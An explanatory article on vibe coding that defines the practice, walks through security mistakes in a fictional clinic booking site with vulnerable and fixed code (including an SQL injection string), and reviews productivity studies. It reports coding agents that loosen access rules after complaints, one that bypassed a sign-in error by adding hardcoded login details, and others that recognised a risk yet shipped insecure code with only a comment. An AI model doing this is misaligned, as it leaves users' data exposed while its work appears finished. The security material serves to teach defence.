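# Vibe coding with AI assistants: where it speeds up software work and where it produces basic security mistakes

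## What vibe coding is and how a web application protects its data

Vibe coding is a way of building software in which a person tells an AI tool in ordinary language what the program should do, tries the result and asks for changes, without closely reading the code. The practice spread in 2025, when large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, became good enough at programming to produce whole working applications. People who cannot program now build and publish software this way, and experienced programmers use it for prototypes and small tools. The method is quick, but it leaves many security decisions to the tool, often without the user realizing it.

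### Where the term came from

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, coined the term "vibe coding" in a February 2025 post on X, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted in full a few weeks later. Karpathy spoke his requests aloud instead of typing them, accepted every change the tool proposed, and no longer read the diffs, which show the lines a change adds or removes. He pasted in error messages without comment, and this usually fixed the problem. When it didn't, he worked around the bug or asked for random changes until it went away. He wanted to "forget that the code even exists", and thought this acceptable for "throwaway weekend projects".

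The meaning of "vibe coding" began to widen almost at once. In *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*, Willison (2025) complained that people already used the term for any code written with AI help. The wider use continued, and Collins Dictionary made the term its Word of the Year for 2025. According to The Jordan Times' *'Vibe coding' named word of the year by Collins dictionary*, Collins defined it as software development that "turns natural language into computer code using AI", without mentioning whether anyone reads the code.

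Professionals then needed another name for their work, and in early 2026 Karpathy suggested "agentic engineering". Gutowska (2026), in *What is agentic engineering?*, explained this as using engineering expertise to direct and oversee AI agents. Fowler (2026), in *Vibe Coding*, prefers "agentic programming" for the many programmers who let an LLM write all their code but still review it and care about its structure. Osmani, in *Agentic Engineering*, asked people to stop using one term for both this practice and vibe coding. Not all researchers separate the two. Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, deliberately use "vibe coding" broadly, with more or less human review depending on the tool. A statistic about "vibe coding" can therefore refer to either practice or both.

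### One test: does a person read the code and answer for it?

In a 2025 essay, Willison treats code as ordinary software development if a person has reviewed it, tested it thoroughly and could explain to someone else how it works, even if an LLM wrote every line. Willison would not commit code that failed this test. (A commit is a saved set of changes to a program's code.) Work that passes is AI-assisted programming, while work that nobody has read closely is vibe coding. This distinction is useful for security because reading the code is when a person would notice that a check is missing. Karpathy has since drawn a similar distinction. Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* quotes him as saying that vibe coding raises the floor for everyone, while in agentic engineering "you're still responsible for your software just as before".

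The test can be hard to apply in practice. Willison (2026), in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, admitted to no longer reviewing every line of code, even in production software, which real users depend on. Willison compared this to working in a large company, where a programmer relies on another team's service and reads its code only when something breaks, but noted that a team, unlike an AI tool, has a reputation to lose. Each time unread code turns out fine, programmers are more tempted to trust the tool, even when it is wrong. Some skilled programmers are drifting towards vibe coding because the tools have improved.

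Someone who examines a finished program can often tell which parts an AI tool wrote, but not whether anyone read them. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, therefore had to use authorship as a stand-in. They counted a program as vibe-coded if an AI tool had made the first commit and had written at least 90% of both the commits and the lines. That is reasonable, though it would also include a program whose careful programmer let an agent write the code and then checked all of it.

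### Agents for programmers, and platforms that host the result

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the code editor Cursor are made mainly for programmers. According to Willison (2026) in *Agentic Engineering Patterns*, they differ from chatbots in that they can run code as well as write it, so they can test their own work and try again. They work on a repository, the folder that holds a project's files and their change history. The user can open and read the code, and normally decides where the finished program will run.

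Platforms such as Lovable, Replit and Base44 are designed for a wider public. The user types requests into a web page and sees the application being built beside the conversation. The platform can also supply the database, the sign-in system and the hosting (the computers that keep the application online). Publishing takes a click or two, and a user can do all of this without opening a code file.

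Either kind of tool can be used with or without vibe coding. A programmer can read everything Lovable produces, and a beginner can install Claude Code and approve whatever it proposes. Jha and colleagues similarly classify ways of using a tool, rather than products, into six levels of autonomy, from autocomplete (level 0) to agents that start maintenance work on their own (level 5). The same agent works at level 2 when a person approves each set of edits, and at level 4 when it plans, writes and tests code unattended and the person sees only the outcome. From level 3, the agent runs commands itself, so a mistake can affect the user's own computer as well as the code.

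### A session from request to publication

Suppose a piano teacher wants a website for booking lessons. The teacher types a request for one where parents can sign up, book a lesson and see their bookings, and the teacher can see everyone's.

A harness is the software that gives a coding agent its tools, instructions and checks. It adds standing instructions and relevant parts of any existing code to the request before it reaches the model. A model can read only a limited amount of text at one time, called its context window, and a large project does not fit. The harness or the agent has to pick out what seems relevant, and the model works without the rest.

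Next the model makes a plan, which might include a sign-up page, a calendar, a table of bookings and an overview for the teacher. The teacher has said what each person should see, but unless the teacher also asks how the program will stop people from seeing more, that choice is left to the model.

Then the agent writes and runs the code. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, describe the cycle precisely:

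1. The harness sends the model the task and everything that has happened so far.
2. The model replies with text, which may include a tool call, a structured instruction such as "create this file" or "run the tests".
3. The harness carries out the call, in some set-ups only after the user gives permission.
4. The harness adds the result to the record and sends the whole record back to the model.

The cycle repeats until the model reports that the task is complete. In Karpathy's account of early 2025, the user copied error messages into the tool by hand. Agents now find most errors themselves from failed tests and program logs. The user still reports problems visible only on the screen, such as a "Book" button that does nothing, and pastes in any message that appears. The agent changes the code, and the user tries again.

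Finally, the piano teacher presses "Publish" with no colleague to review the agent's work. In a software company, that work would often become a pull request, a set of proposed changes that a colleague reviews before they become part of the main program.

This cycle is good at removing faults that a person or a test detects, such as a button that doesn't work. It can miss a database that would give any parent the phone numbers of all the other families, because that fault produces no error message and the teacher's screen looks normal.

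### How many people work this way

AI tools have become routine among professional programmers. The *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, received 30,903 responses from 169 countries. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 73% of respondents who use AI coding assistants or agents do so daily. Coding agents had become the most common type of tool, used by 66% of AI users, just ahead of chatbots at 63%. The leading agents were Claude Code (66%) and GitHub Copilot (59%).

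Daily use of AI agents at work has risen quickly, from 14% of respondents in 2025 to 37% in a smaller poll in April 2026, described in Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026).

Much of this is not vibe coding in the narrow sense. In the 2026 survey, 67% used AI to write code in areas they already knew, and only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems. 48% said they trust AI output when they can easily verify it, while 7% said they trust it for many tasks, including important decisions. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reported that nearly 72% said vibe coding was not part of their professional work, but those answers came a year earlier, before most of the growth in agents.

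All of these percentages come from surveys of volunteers. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that Stack Overflow recruits respondents mainly through its own site, blog and mailing list, and that it changed its main question about AI use in 2026, so comparisons between years are rough. Robbes and colleagues instead searched 128,018 projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, for traces that coding agents leave, such as configuration files and "co-authored by" lines. They estimated that 22% to 29% of the projects had used a coding agent by February 2026. Users can switch many of these traces off, so the true share may be higher.

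For people who are not programmers, the best figures come from the platforms, which have an incentive to publish large ones. Lovable opened in November 2024, and its users had created more than 60 million projects by August 2026, according to the company's *We just raised $400M in Series C funding* (2026). In November its head of growth, Verna (2026), reported in *How did Lovable grow so fast?* that users were creating 1.2 million new projects a week and that applications built on the platform received over a billion visits a month. A project may be a ten-minute experiment that nobody opened again, so the number of visits is more informative. In June, Stan (2026) reported in the news article *Lovable* that, by the company's own count, about 80% of the people building on Lovable are non-technical. Most of these non-technical users presumably could not review the code.

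### Browser, server and database

People mostly vibe-code web applications, which made up 96% of the 9,041 programs that Deng and colleagues collected. A web application is a program that people use through a browser, like online banking or the piano teacher's booking site. It usually has three parts, and the differences between them explain most of what can go wrong.

The first part runs in the visitor's browser, where it draws the pages and reacts to clicks. The browser has to download this code, so any visitor can read it using tools included in every major browser. Visitors can also change the code on their own machine, or ignore it and send requests they wrote themselves. Hiding the "See all bookings" button from parents therefore tidies the page but does not protect the bookings.

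The second part is the server, a computer that the application's owner or a hosting company controls. Visitors can't read or change its code. The browser sends it requests ("show the bookings of parent 41") and the server sends back data. The server has to check every request, because anyone can send any request, including ones the page in the browser was not supposed to allow.

The database stores the information in tables, with one row per booking and columns for the child's name, the time and the parent's phone number. Traditionally, only the server talks to the database. Many applications from AI platforms leave out most of the server, and the browser code contacts a hosted database directly through a service such as Supabase, which Lovable's applications commonly use. This saves a lot of work, but the database then has to check requests itself. If its rules for doing so are missing,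 nothing else prevents a stranger from accessing the data.

### Who may see what

Authentication is checking who a user is. The booking site does this when a parent signs in with an email address and a password.

Authorization means checking what an identified user may see or change. Parent 41 may cancel her own daughter's lesson but not anyone else's. Beginners often confuse authorization with authentication, and an application can identify its users correctly without checking what they may access. If parent 41 signs in properly, changes the number in her request to 42 and receives another family's bookings, the site has broken access control, a flaw that lets someone read or change data they have no right to.

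Row-level security puts authorization in the database itself, through rules that set who may read or write each row. On the booking site, a rule would release a row only to the parent whose number is in it. The rule applies however the request arrives, even if a visitor has bypassed the website.

A secret is a password, key or token that gives access to a system and must not be published. For example, the key that lets the booking site charge cards through a payment company belongs on the server, because every visitor could read it in the browser code. Not every key is a secret, which causes confusion. Supabase issues one key that is meant to appear in the browser and is harmless as long as the row-level rules are sound. It also issues a secret key for administrators that bypasses those rules.

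### How security specialists rate and record flaws

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to break a program's security. The request for parent 42's bookings exploits one. Specialists usually rate severity from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), based on how easy an attack is and how much damage it could do. Scores from 7.0 count as high and those from 9.0 as critical. A flaw that lets anyone on the internet download a whole customer table without signing in scores far higher than one that reveals which version of a program a server runs. The score does not show whether an attack has happened.

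A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Deng and colleagues cite one that directly concerns vibe coding, CVE-2025-48757, with a severity of 9.3. Databases behind sites made with Lovable had inadequate row-level security, so attackers could access users' data without signing in. Most CVEs concern widely used products. A vulnerability in one piano teacher's website would not normally get an entry, so CVE counts are a poor measure of how many small vibe-coded sites are insecure.

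The OWASP Top 10 is a widely used list of the main categories of web security risk. The non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project revises it every few years. Broken access control has ranked first since the 2021 edition. Another long-standing category is injection, in which a program treats a visitor's input as a command. For example, text typed into the booking site's search box could make the database delete its records.

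## The basic security mistakes, shown in one small application

Suppose the manager of a clinic asks an AI tool to "let patients book and see their appointments". A few minutes later the clinic has a website with a sign-in page, a calendar and a page called "My appointments". In the clinic's database, record 17 belongs to a patient named Ana and record 18 to a patient named Ben. Each record holds a name, a phone number, and the time and reason for every visit.

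The clinic is fictional and its code is shorter than real code would be, but Deng and colleagues found real cases of most of the mistakes below. Broken access control was the largest group. Exploiting these mistakes usually takes little more than a browser.

### A server address with no login check

When Ana opens her page, the code in her browser requests record 17 from the clinic's server. The agent wrote these lines of JavaScript to handle the request:

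```js
app.get('/api/records/:id', async (req, res) => {
  const record = await db.getRecord(req.params.id)
  res.json(record)
})
```

The first line matches any address made up of `/api/records/` followed by a record number. The second fetches the record with that number and the third sends it back, but no line checks who sent the request.

The manager has no reason to suspect this, because the site has a sign-in page and "My appointments" doesn't open without a password. But the sign-in page only controls what the browser shows. A stranger who types the address of Ana's record into a browser can read it, then go on to records 18, 19 and 20, or write a short script to collect them all.

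The fix is to make the server refuse requests from people who have not signed in. One line, placed above the addresses it should protect, covers all of them:

```js
app.use('/api', requireLogin)
```

Here `requireLogin` stands for a function that stops any request without proof of a current sign-in. The sign-in address must be exempt, or nobody could sign in. OWASP's *Authorization Cheat Sheet* recommends checks that apply to the whole application over those added address by address, since an attacker needs only one gap. Deng and colleagues describe an application with 11 such gaps, where the agent had added a key check for a new group of addresses but left the older ones open. In another application, the server let in anyone who entered a registered email address. A code comment said the password check would be added later, but nobody added it.

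### A login check without an ownership check

With that line in place, Ana has to sign in to get record 17. If she then changes 17 to 18 in the address, she gets Ben's record, including the reason for his visit. The code never compares her account with the owner of the record.

Security specialists call this an insecure direct object reference. Any stranger could do the same after registering as a new patient. The manager doesn't notice the flaw because signing in as a test patient and clicking through the pages requests only that patient's own record.

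The fix adds a comparison:

```js
app.get('/api/records/:id', async (req, res) => {
  const record = await db.getRecord(req.params.id)
  if (!record || record.userId !== req.user.id) {
    return res.sendStatus(404)
  }
  res.json(record)
})
```

Ana can edit the number in the address but not `req.user.id`, which comes from her sign-in. If she requests Ben's record, she gets a 404 ("not found"), the same answer as for a record that doesn't exist.

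OWASP also suggests leaving the number out where possible. The address could be `/api/my-record`, and the server would find the right record from the sign-in. Replacing 17 and 18 with long random identifiers makes guessing harder, but OWASP doesn't consider this enough, because anyone who obtains an identifier, for example from a forwarded link, could still use it. The addresses for changing and cancelling appointments also need the ownership check. Otherwise Ana could still cancel Ben's appointment, even though she can't read it. The receptionist needs a separate rule because they have to see everyone's appointments.

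### A check made only in the browser

The agent might instead build "My appointments" like this, in code that runs in the browser:

```js
const all = await fetch('/api/appointments').then(r => r.json())
const mine = all.filter(a => a.userId === user.id)
showAppointments(mine)
```

Ana's browser downloads every patient's appointments and then displays only hers. The page looks correct, but she can read Ben's appointments with the browser's built-in tools.

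The fix is to do the filtering on the server, so that Ben's appointments never reach Ana's computer:

```js
app.get('/api/appointments', async (req, res) => {
  res.json(await db.appointmentsOf(req.user.id))
})
```

OWASP accepts checks in the browser as a convenience for users, but never as the thing that decides access.

Professional teams make this mistake too. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-AM0R21ZY* describes a case in Supabase's dashboard. The August 2026 patch fixed the flaw. The dashboard greyed out its AI assistant for projects marked as sensitive under a health-privacy add-on, but the server did not enforce the restriction, so a signed-in member of the organization could bypass it by sending the request directly. That would have sent table and column names to an outside AI company, a much smaller leak than patient records.

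### A public database key without row-level rules

Now suppose the agent leaves out most of the server, and the clinic's browser code contacts a Supabase database directly:

```js
const supabase = createClient(PROJECT_ADDRESS, PUBLISHABLE_KEY)
const { data } = await supabase.from('appointments')
  .select('*').eq('user_id', user.id)
```

The last line requests only Ana's rows, but it runs in the browser, so a visitor can remove that condition. Visitors can also read the project address and the key. Anyone with these two values can query the database, according to the Supabase instructions from Expo, a toolkit for building mobile apps.

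The key identifies the clinic's project, not a person. When Ana signs in, her browser receives a token, a signed piece of text that establishes who she is, and sends it with each later request. The database can then compare the person in the token with the owner of each row, if someone has written a rule requiring it. Supabase's *Securing your data* therefore describes the key as safe to expose only when row-level security is on.

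The clinic's data is exposed if row-level security is off. It is also exposed if row-level security is on with a rule like this one:

```sql
alter table appointments enable row level security;
create policy "Allow reading" on appointments
  for select to anon, authenticated
  using (true);
```

`anon` means visitors who have not signed in, and `authenticated` means those who have. The database releases only rows that meet the condition after `using`, and every row meets the condition `true`. This rule suits a list of opening hours, but it can easily end up on patient data. Switching on row-level security without any rules blocks all access through the public key, so "My appointments" goes blank. The manager reports the blank page, and adding this rule makes the appointments reappear.

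A correct version for the clinic is longer:

```sql
alter table appointments enable row level security;
revoke all on appointments from anon, authenticated;
grant select, insert on appointments to authenticated;

create policy "See own appointments" on appointments
  for select to authenticated
  using ((select auth.uid()) = user_id);

create policy "Book for oneself" on appointments
  for insert to authenticated
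  with check ((select auth.uid()) = user_id);
```

Supabase's *Row Level Security* explains that the database makes two separate checks. Grants determine whether a group of users may perform an operation on a table, and policies determine which rows the operation covers. `auth.uid()` identifies the user making the request. The database adds the condition after `using` to every query. The condition after `with check` applies to new rows, so Ana can't make a booking in Ben's name.

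The same request for all appointments then has very different results:

| Who sends the request | Row-level security off, or `using (true)` | Ownership rules as above |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger with the public key | Every appointment | Nothing |
| Ana, signed in | Every appointment | Ana's appointments |
| Anyone with the secret key | Every appointment | Every appointment |

The middle column applies only if the grants exist. For a long time, Supabase created them automatically for each new table. They cover writing as well as reading, so with row-level security off a stranger could also change or delete appointments. The agent can also bypass a sound rule by accident. If it creates a view (a saved query that behaves like a table) for tomorrow's schedule, the rules on the appointments table don't apply to the view unless the agent configures it to use them.

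Supabase has been changing its defaults. In January, Supabase (2026) reported that tables made in its dashboard have row-level security on by default, but tables made with other tools may not. The company emails project owners about unprotected tables. In April, Supabase (2026) announced that new tables would be unreachable through its public interface until someone grants access. It explained that people used to review each new table, but agents now create many that nobody reviews. The change became the default for new projects on May 30 and was due to reach existing projects on October 30.

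This doesn't protect an older clinic site, because existing tables keep their grants, according to Supabase's *Securing your API*. On a newer site, a page that tries to read a table without a grant gets an error message containing the command that adds one. An agent that runs that command without also turning on row-level security makes the table public again.

### A secret in browser code or a public repository

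The clinic texts reminders to its patients through a messaging company, which bills whoever owns the key. The agent stores the key in a settings file:

```text
NEXT_PUBLIC_SMS_KEY=...
```

In the popular web framework Next.js, the prefix `NEXT_PUBLIC_` makes the build tool copy a setting into the browser code. Supabase's *API keys* warns against putting it on any key meant only for the server. The reminder button fails if the browser code can't read the messaging key, so an agent might add the prefix to make it work. A stranger can then copy the key, send messages at the clinic's expense and, with many messaging services, read the phone numbers in past messages.

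A secret can also leak from code that never reaches a browser:

```js
const admin = createClient(PROJECT_ADDRESS, 'sb_secret_...')
```

This line is in a server file that visitors can't see, but anyone will be able to read it if the manager later puts the project in a public GitHub repository. Anyone who finds Supabase's secret key can read and change every record, no matter how good the rules are.

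To fix this, the agent should move the reminder code to the server, remove the prefix, and keep all secrets in a settings file that stays out of the repository. The manager must also cancel the exposed keys and issue new ones. Deleting a key from the current code is not enough, because the repository's history keeps the old version and someone may already have copied the key. Supabase automatically cancels its newer secret keys when they turn up in public GitHub repositories, but this does not cover the messaging company's key.

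Disguising a key doesn't help either. Deng and colleagues found a project whose instructions told the agent to protect an OpenAI key in public code by shifting its characters by one or two places. Anyone who reads the code can shift them back. In another project, the agent had written database backups into the project folder, and the user published them with the rest of the project. The backups contained names, email addresses and scrambled passwords.

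### Unchecked input in a query or a page

The manager asks for a search box so that patients can find a past visit by its reason. The agent builds the database query by inserting whatever the patient typed:

```js
const sql = `select * from appointments
  where user_id = '${req.user.id}'
  and reason like '%${req.query.q}%'`
```

Ana types "cough" and finds her visit. Someone else types this:

```text
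' or 1=1 --
```

The quotation mark ends the search text early. `or 1=1` adds an alternative condition that is always true, and the two dashes make the database ignore the rest of the line. The query now returns every patient's appointments, even though it contains an ownership check.

This is an injection flaw, and the fix is to send the query and the input separately, so that the database never treats the input as part of the command:

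```js
db.query(
  'select * from appointments where user_id = $1 and reason like $2',
  [req.user.id, '%' + req.query.q + '%'])
```

The ownership condition is still necessary. Montana State University's *Insecure Direct Object References* shows a query that handles its input in this safe way but still returns any account whose number the attacker enters, because nothing checks who owns the account.

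Web pages have the same problem. Suppose the receptionist's daily list displays the reason for each visit like this:

```js
cell.innerHTML = appointment.reason
```

`innerHTML` makes the browser treat the text as part of the page, including any program code in it. A stranger can book an appointment and enter code as the reason. The code then runs in the receptionist's browser with the receptionist's permissions, and could fetch every record and send it elsewhere. Using `textContent` instead makes the browser display the reason as plain text.

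### Publication open to anyone

Finally, the manager asks for a list of tomorrow's patients to show at the front desk. It has no sign-in because only the desk computer will open it. When the manager presses "Publish", the platform offers a setting that is already filled in:

```text
Who can open this site: Anyone with the link
```

The list appears on the desk computer, as it should, but it would also appear on any other computer that opened the same address. Even if the address is long and hard to guess, a colleague might forward it or a search engine might find it, and a stranger would then have names, phone numbers and reasons for visits.

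The manager should restrict the site to named staff accounts before any real patient data goes in. OWASP's general advice is to deny access by default, to be able to justify each exception, and not to rely on a product's default settings. It applies the same advice to stored files, which for a clinic might be scanned referral letters. The database rules are still necessary after the page is restricted, because a stranger with the address and public key of an unprotected database can read it without going through the page.

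### Why ordinary use does not reveal a missing restriction

In almost every one of these cases the manager had a website that worked. A short argument explains why the mistakes are so easy to miss:

1. The manager judges the website by what it visibly does.
2. A restriction only makes a difference to requests that the website should refuse. In normal use people don't send those, so a website without the restriction looks the same as one that has it.
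3. Trying the website out in the normal way therefore can't show whether the restriction is there.

The first premise is close to the definition of vibe coding. A manager who reads the code, or asks a programmer to read it, has other evidence to judge by.

The second premise has exceptions. A patient who searches for "Crohn's" will get an error from the unsafe search box, because the apostrophe ends the search text early. If "My appointments" listed Ben's visits, Ana would notice, but the manager might not. With a single test patient in the database, a list of all appointments is identical to a list of that patient's appointments. longform.social's *Software supply chain risks join the OWASP top 10 list* quotes a remark that people often test from one point of view, even where they use security scanners, although an application may have twenty kinds of user.

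Experience with the tools doesn't remove the problem. In *I scanned my own Supabase project and found 17 tables*, Perufitlife describes running two products on Supabase for more than a year and assuming that row-level security was on everywhere. A short script then found 17 tables that anyone could read with the public key, a problem that months of ordinary use had not revealed. This is only one pseudonymous developer's account.

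The conclusion applies only to normal use. The manager could create a second test patient and try to open the first one's record, or open the front-desk list on a phone that isn't signed in. Supabase recommends automatic tests that try each operation as the owner, as another user and as a signed-out visitor. When a policy blocks a change to someone else's row, the database often changes nothing and reports no error, so the test has to read the row afterwards to confirm it hasn't changed.

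The feedback an agent receives is also lopsided. If a rule is too strict for Ana to see her appointment, she complains and the agent loosens it, but nobody complains about a rule that is too loose. Over many rounds of requests and corrections, the restrictions are more likely to weaken than to tighten. Deng and colleagues found an extreme example, in which an agent got around a sign-in error by adding a second way to log in, with the login details written into the code.

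One could argue that a good agent should add the restrictions without being asked, since a competent programmer would take "their appointments" to mean each patient's own. In one experiment, an agent usually did supply such missing rules. Deng and colleagues restored real projects to the point just before a flaw appeared and had an agent build the same feature again. For 22 flaws that broke a security rule the request had left unstated, the flaw came back in 16 of 66 attempts (24%). When the request added that the code should be ready for production, still without mentioning the flaw, it came back in 4 of 66 (6%). These tasks had all gone wrong once already, so the rates may not hold for ordinary requests.

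The objection is right that a better agent will leave out fewer restrictions, but the remaining omissions will be no easier to see. A manager who gets a bad attempt has a website that looks like the good ones. Agents also don't always fix the risks they recognize. Across the experiment, the flaw appeared in 434 attempts, and in 90 of those the agent had acknowledged the risk and delivered the insecure code anyway. It often left a warning or a comment instead of a fix, and a comment in the code doesn't help someone who doesn't read code.

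The agent can't infer some restrictions from the request, such as whether a mother may see her sixteen-year-old son's appointments, or whether the receptionist needs the reasons for visits or only the times. It can ask the manager, or it can refuse access until someone requests it. The second option is OWASP's "deny by default". It is particularly useful in vibe coding because the manager will find out about a wrong refusal when the mother phones the clinic, whereas her son may never know if the agent wrongly gives her access.

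## How much faster individual developers work: experiments and surveys

The clinic manager had a working website within minutes but would have had none without the AI tool, so there is no clear way to say how much faster it made the work. For people who can program, researchers can compare similar work done with and without AI. The most reliable comparisons are randomized experiments, in which chance decides who may use AI, or on which tasks. Without randomization, a study might only show that fast programmers like AI, or that people save it for easy jobs.

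In these experiments, developers using AI assistants took anywhere from 56% less time to 19% more. The tasks and programmers differed, and the tools changed a great deal from one experiment to the next.

### Early experiments with GitHub Copilot

The early experiments tested GitHub Copilot when it was still an autocomplete tool. It suggested the next lines as a programmer typed, but it could not run or test code.

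For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues recruited 95 freelance programmers and gave Copilot to 45 of them, chosen at random. Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot. Every participant had to write a toy web server in JavaScript that reads the text of a request and produces the text of a reply. They finished when their code passed twelve automatic tests, which they could see in advance. Faster finishers earned more, up to $160.

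Among those who finished, the Copilot group took an average of 71 minutes and the others took 161, a reduction of 56%. The groups were small, so the estimate is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects consistent with the data, runs from 21% to 89%. Less experienced programmers seemed to benefit more.

The job suited an AI tool unusually well because it was short, it came with an exact description, and the public code that models learn from contains many similar servers. The researchers did not examine code quality, so a server with a security hole would have counted as finished if it passed the twelve tests.

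*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyzed experiments that Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer ran in 2022 and 2023 with 4,867 developers doing their ordinary work. Each company gave a random group of developers access to Copilot before the rest. Developers who used it completed 26% more pull requests a week. The standard error of 10.3 points implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46%.

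Only 8.5% of the Microsoft developers offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks, and 30% to 40% of developers across the three companies never tried it. Comparing everyone who had access with everyone who didn't would therefore understate the effect on those who used it. Cui and colleagues instead used the random offer to estimate the effect on developers who took up Copilot because of it, and the 26% applies to them. The separate estimates were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, and only Microsoft's is clearly different from zero.

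At Microsoft, the only company in this study with data on seniority, newer employees raised their output by 27% to 39%, depending on the measure, and longer-serving ones by 8% to 13%. People often cite the study as evidence that AI helps junior programmers most, but the differences between the two groups could be due to chance.

Pull requests are also an indirect measure of speed. Cui and colleagues argue that a company's habits keep the size of pull requests fairly stable, but a developer could still produce more of them by splitting work into smaller requests or working longer hours. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* describes a report on more than 500 developers by Multitudes, a company that tracks the work of software teams. The developers merged 27% more pull requests and made 20% more commits outside their normal hours. The report doesn't prove that AI caused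 either change, but if developers work longer hours, their weekly output can rise faster than their hourly output.

Microsoft ended its experiment early because developers in the comparison group had heard about AI coding tools and wanted Copilot too. This problem grew much worse in later trials.

### Experienced programmers who were slower with AI

By early 2025, AI coding tools could edit several files and run commands. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), which measures what AI systems can do, tested them on experts' real work. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

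Each task went through the same steps:

1. The developer described a real piece of work on the project, such as fixing a bug, that would take up to about two hours.
2. The developer predicted how long it would take with AI and without.
3. A simulated coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI.
4. The developer did the work, usually with a screen recorder running, and submitted it for the project's normal review.
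5. The developer reported the total time, including any corrections after the review.

Developers described each task before a coin toss decided whether they could use AI, so they could not make the tasks bigger or smaller to suit the tool. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. Becker and colleagues calculated the effect as

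$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time without AI}} - 1$$

so a negative number means that AI saved time. The raw averages gave +34%, but by chance the tasks with AI were slightly harder, judging by the developers' own predictions. After adjusting for this, the researchers found that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%.

This result contradicted the forecasts of both the developers and outside experts. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Among experts who read the study's design, economists predicted a 39% cut and machine-learning experts predicted 38%. After the trial, the developers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

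The screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, reading the results, and doing nothing visible on the screen. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before deleting the changes and solving it by hand.

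Three quarters of the developers reported reading every line the AI wrote, so the trial measured AI-assisted programming rather than vibe coding. The developers might have finished sooner if they had accepted any code that worked, but their projects would probably have rejected it.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found support for five. The developers already knew their code very well, so AI could add little. The projects were large and complicated. The AI was unreliable. It also lacked unwritten knowledge about the code, such as why an odd-looking line had to stay for compatibility with older versions. Finally, developers who overestimated the tool kept using it when it was slowing them down.

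The slowdown was similar for the 44% of developers who had used Cursor before and for those who had not, and it did not shrink noticeably over the first 30 to 50 hours of use, so inexperience with the tool may not explain it. Beyond 50 hours the data suggest a gain, but there are too few tasks to be sure. Developers could also have been slower because they did more thorough work with AI. They wrote 47% more code relative to the expected size of the task, but this could be chance, and those who said their tasks had grown were slowed down less than the others.

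The developers may also have traded some speed for comfort. Several found working with AI less tiring, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. Becker and colleagues warn against applying their result to other settings, especially small new projects and unfamiliar code, where they think large gains are possible. The trial is good evidence about expert maintainers using early-2025 tools, which are now almost two years old.

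### The follow-up trial and the missing tasks

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, as developers were taking up coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, and published it in February. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more).

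Both results are consistent with AI making no difference. METR considers the data unreliable and the estimates probably too low, because the trial missed many of the cases where AI helps most.

More and more developers refused to join METR's study, which requires participants to do about half their tasks without AI. Those who value AI most were the most likely to refuse. This was a predictable result of wider AI use. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that 44% of its respondents used AI tools in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to accept working without AI.

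Between 30% and 50% of the developers who joined told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours by hand.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. With AI, five still take two hours and the other five take one, so AI saves 5 hours out of 20, or 25%. If the developer submits to the trial only the five tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the measured saving is zero.

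After the coin toss, developers were also less likely to finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they tended to give up on the longest ones, the remaining tasks would make work without AI look faster than it was.

Measuring the time also became harder, because a developer can start an agent on one task and work on another while waiting. If the agent takes 40 minutes and the developer spends 30 of them on something else, it's unclear whether to record 40 minutes or 10. Recording 40 makes AI look slower than it is.

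A few other problems make the result harder to interpret but don't clearly bias it up or down. Some developers chose different kinds of tasks now that they had agents, and some said the quality of their work, or the amount of tests and documentation, depended on whether they could use AI. METR thinks AI likely sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much more.

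The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalyzed the published data and found an overall time saving of 6%. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour and 5% on the others. TFD then calculated a saving of 20% by assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that AI helped them about as much as the best cases in the data. TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favor AI, and METR believes that only a minority of tasks and developers are missing. But this kind of calculation cannot include gains larger than those in the data, such as the gain on the task that would have taken 20 hours by hand.

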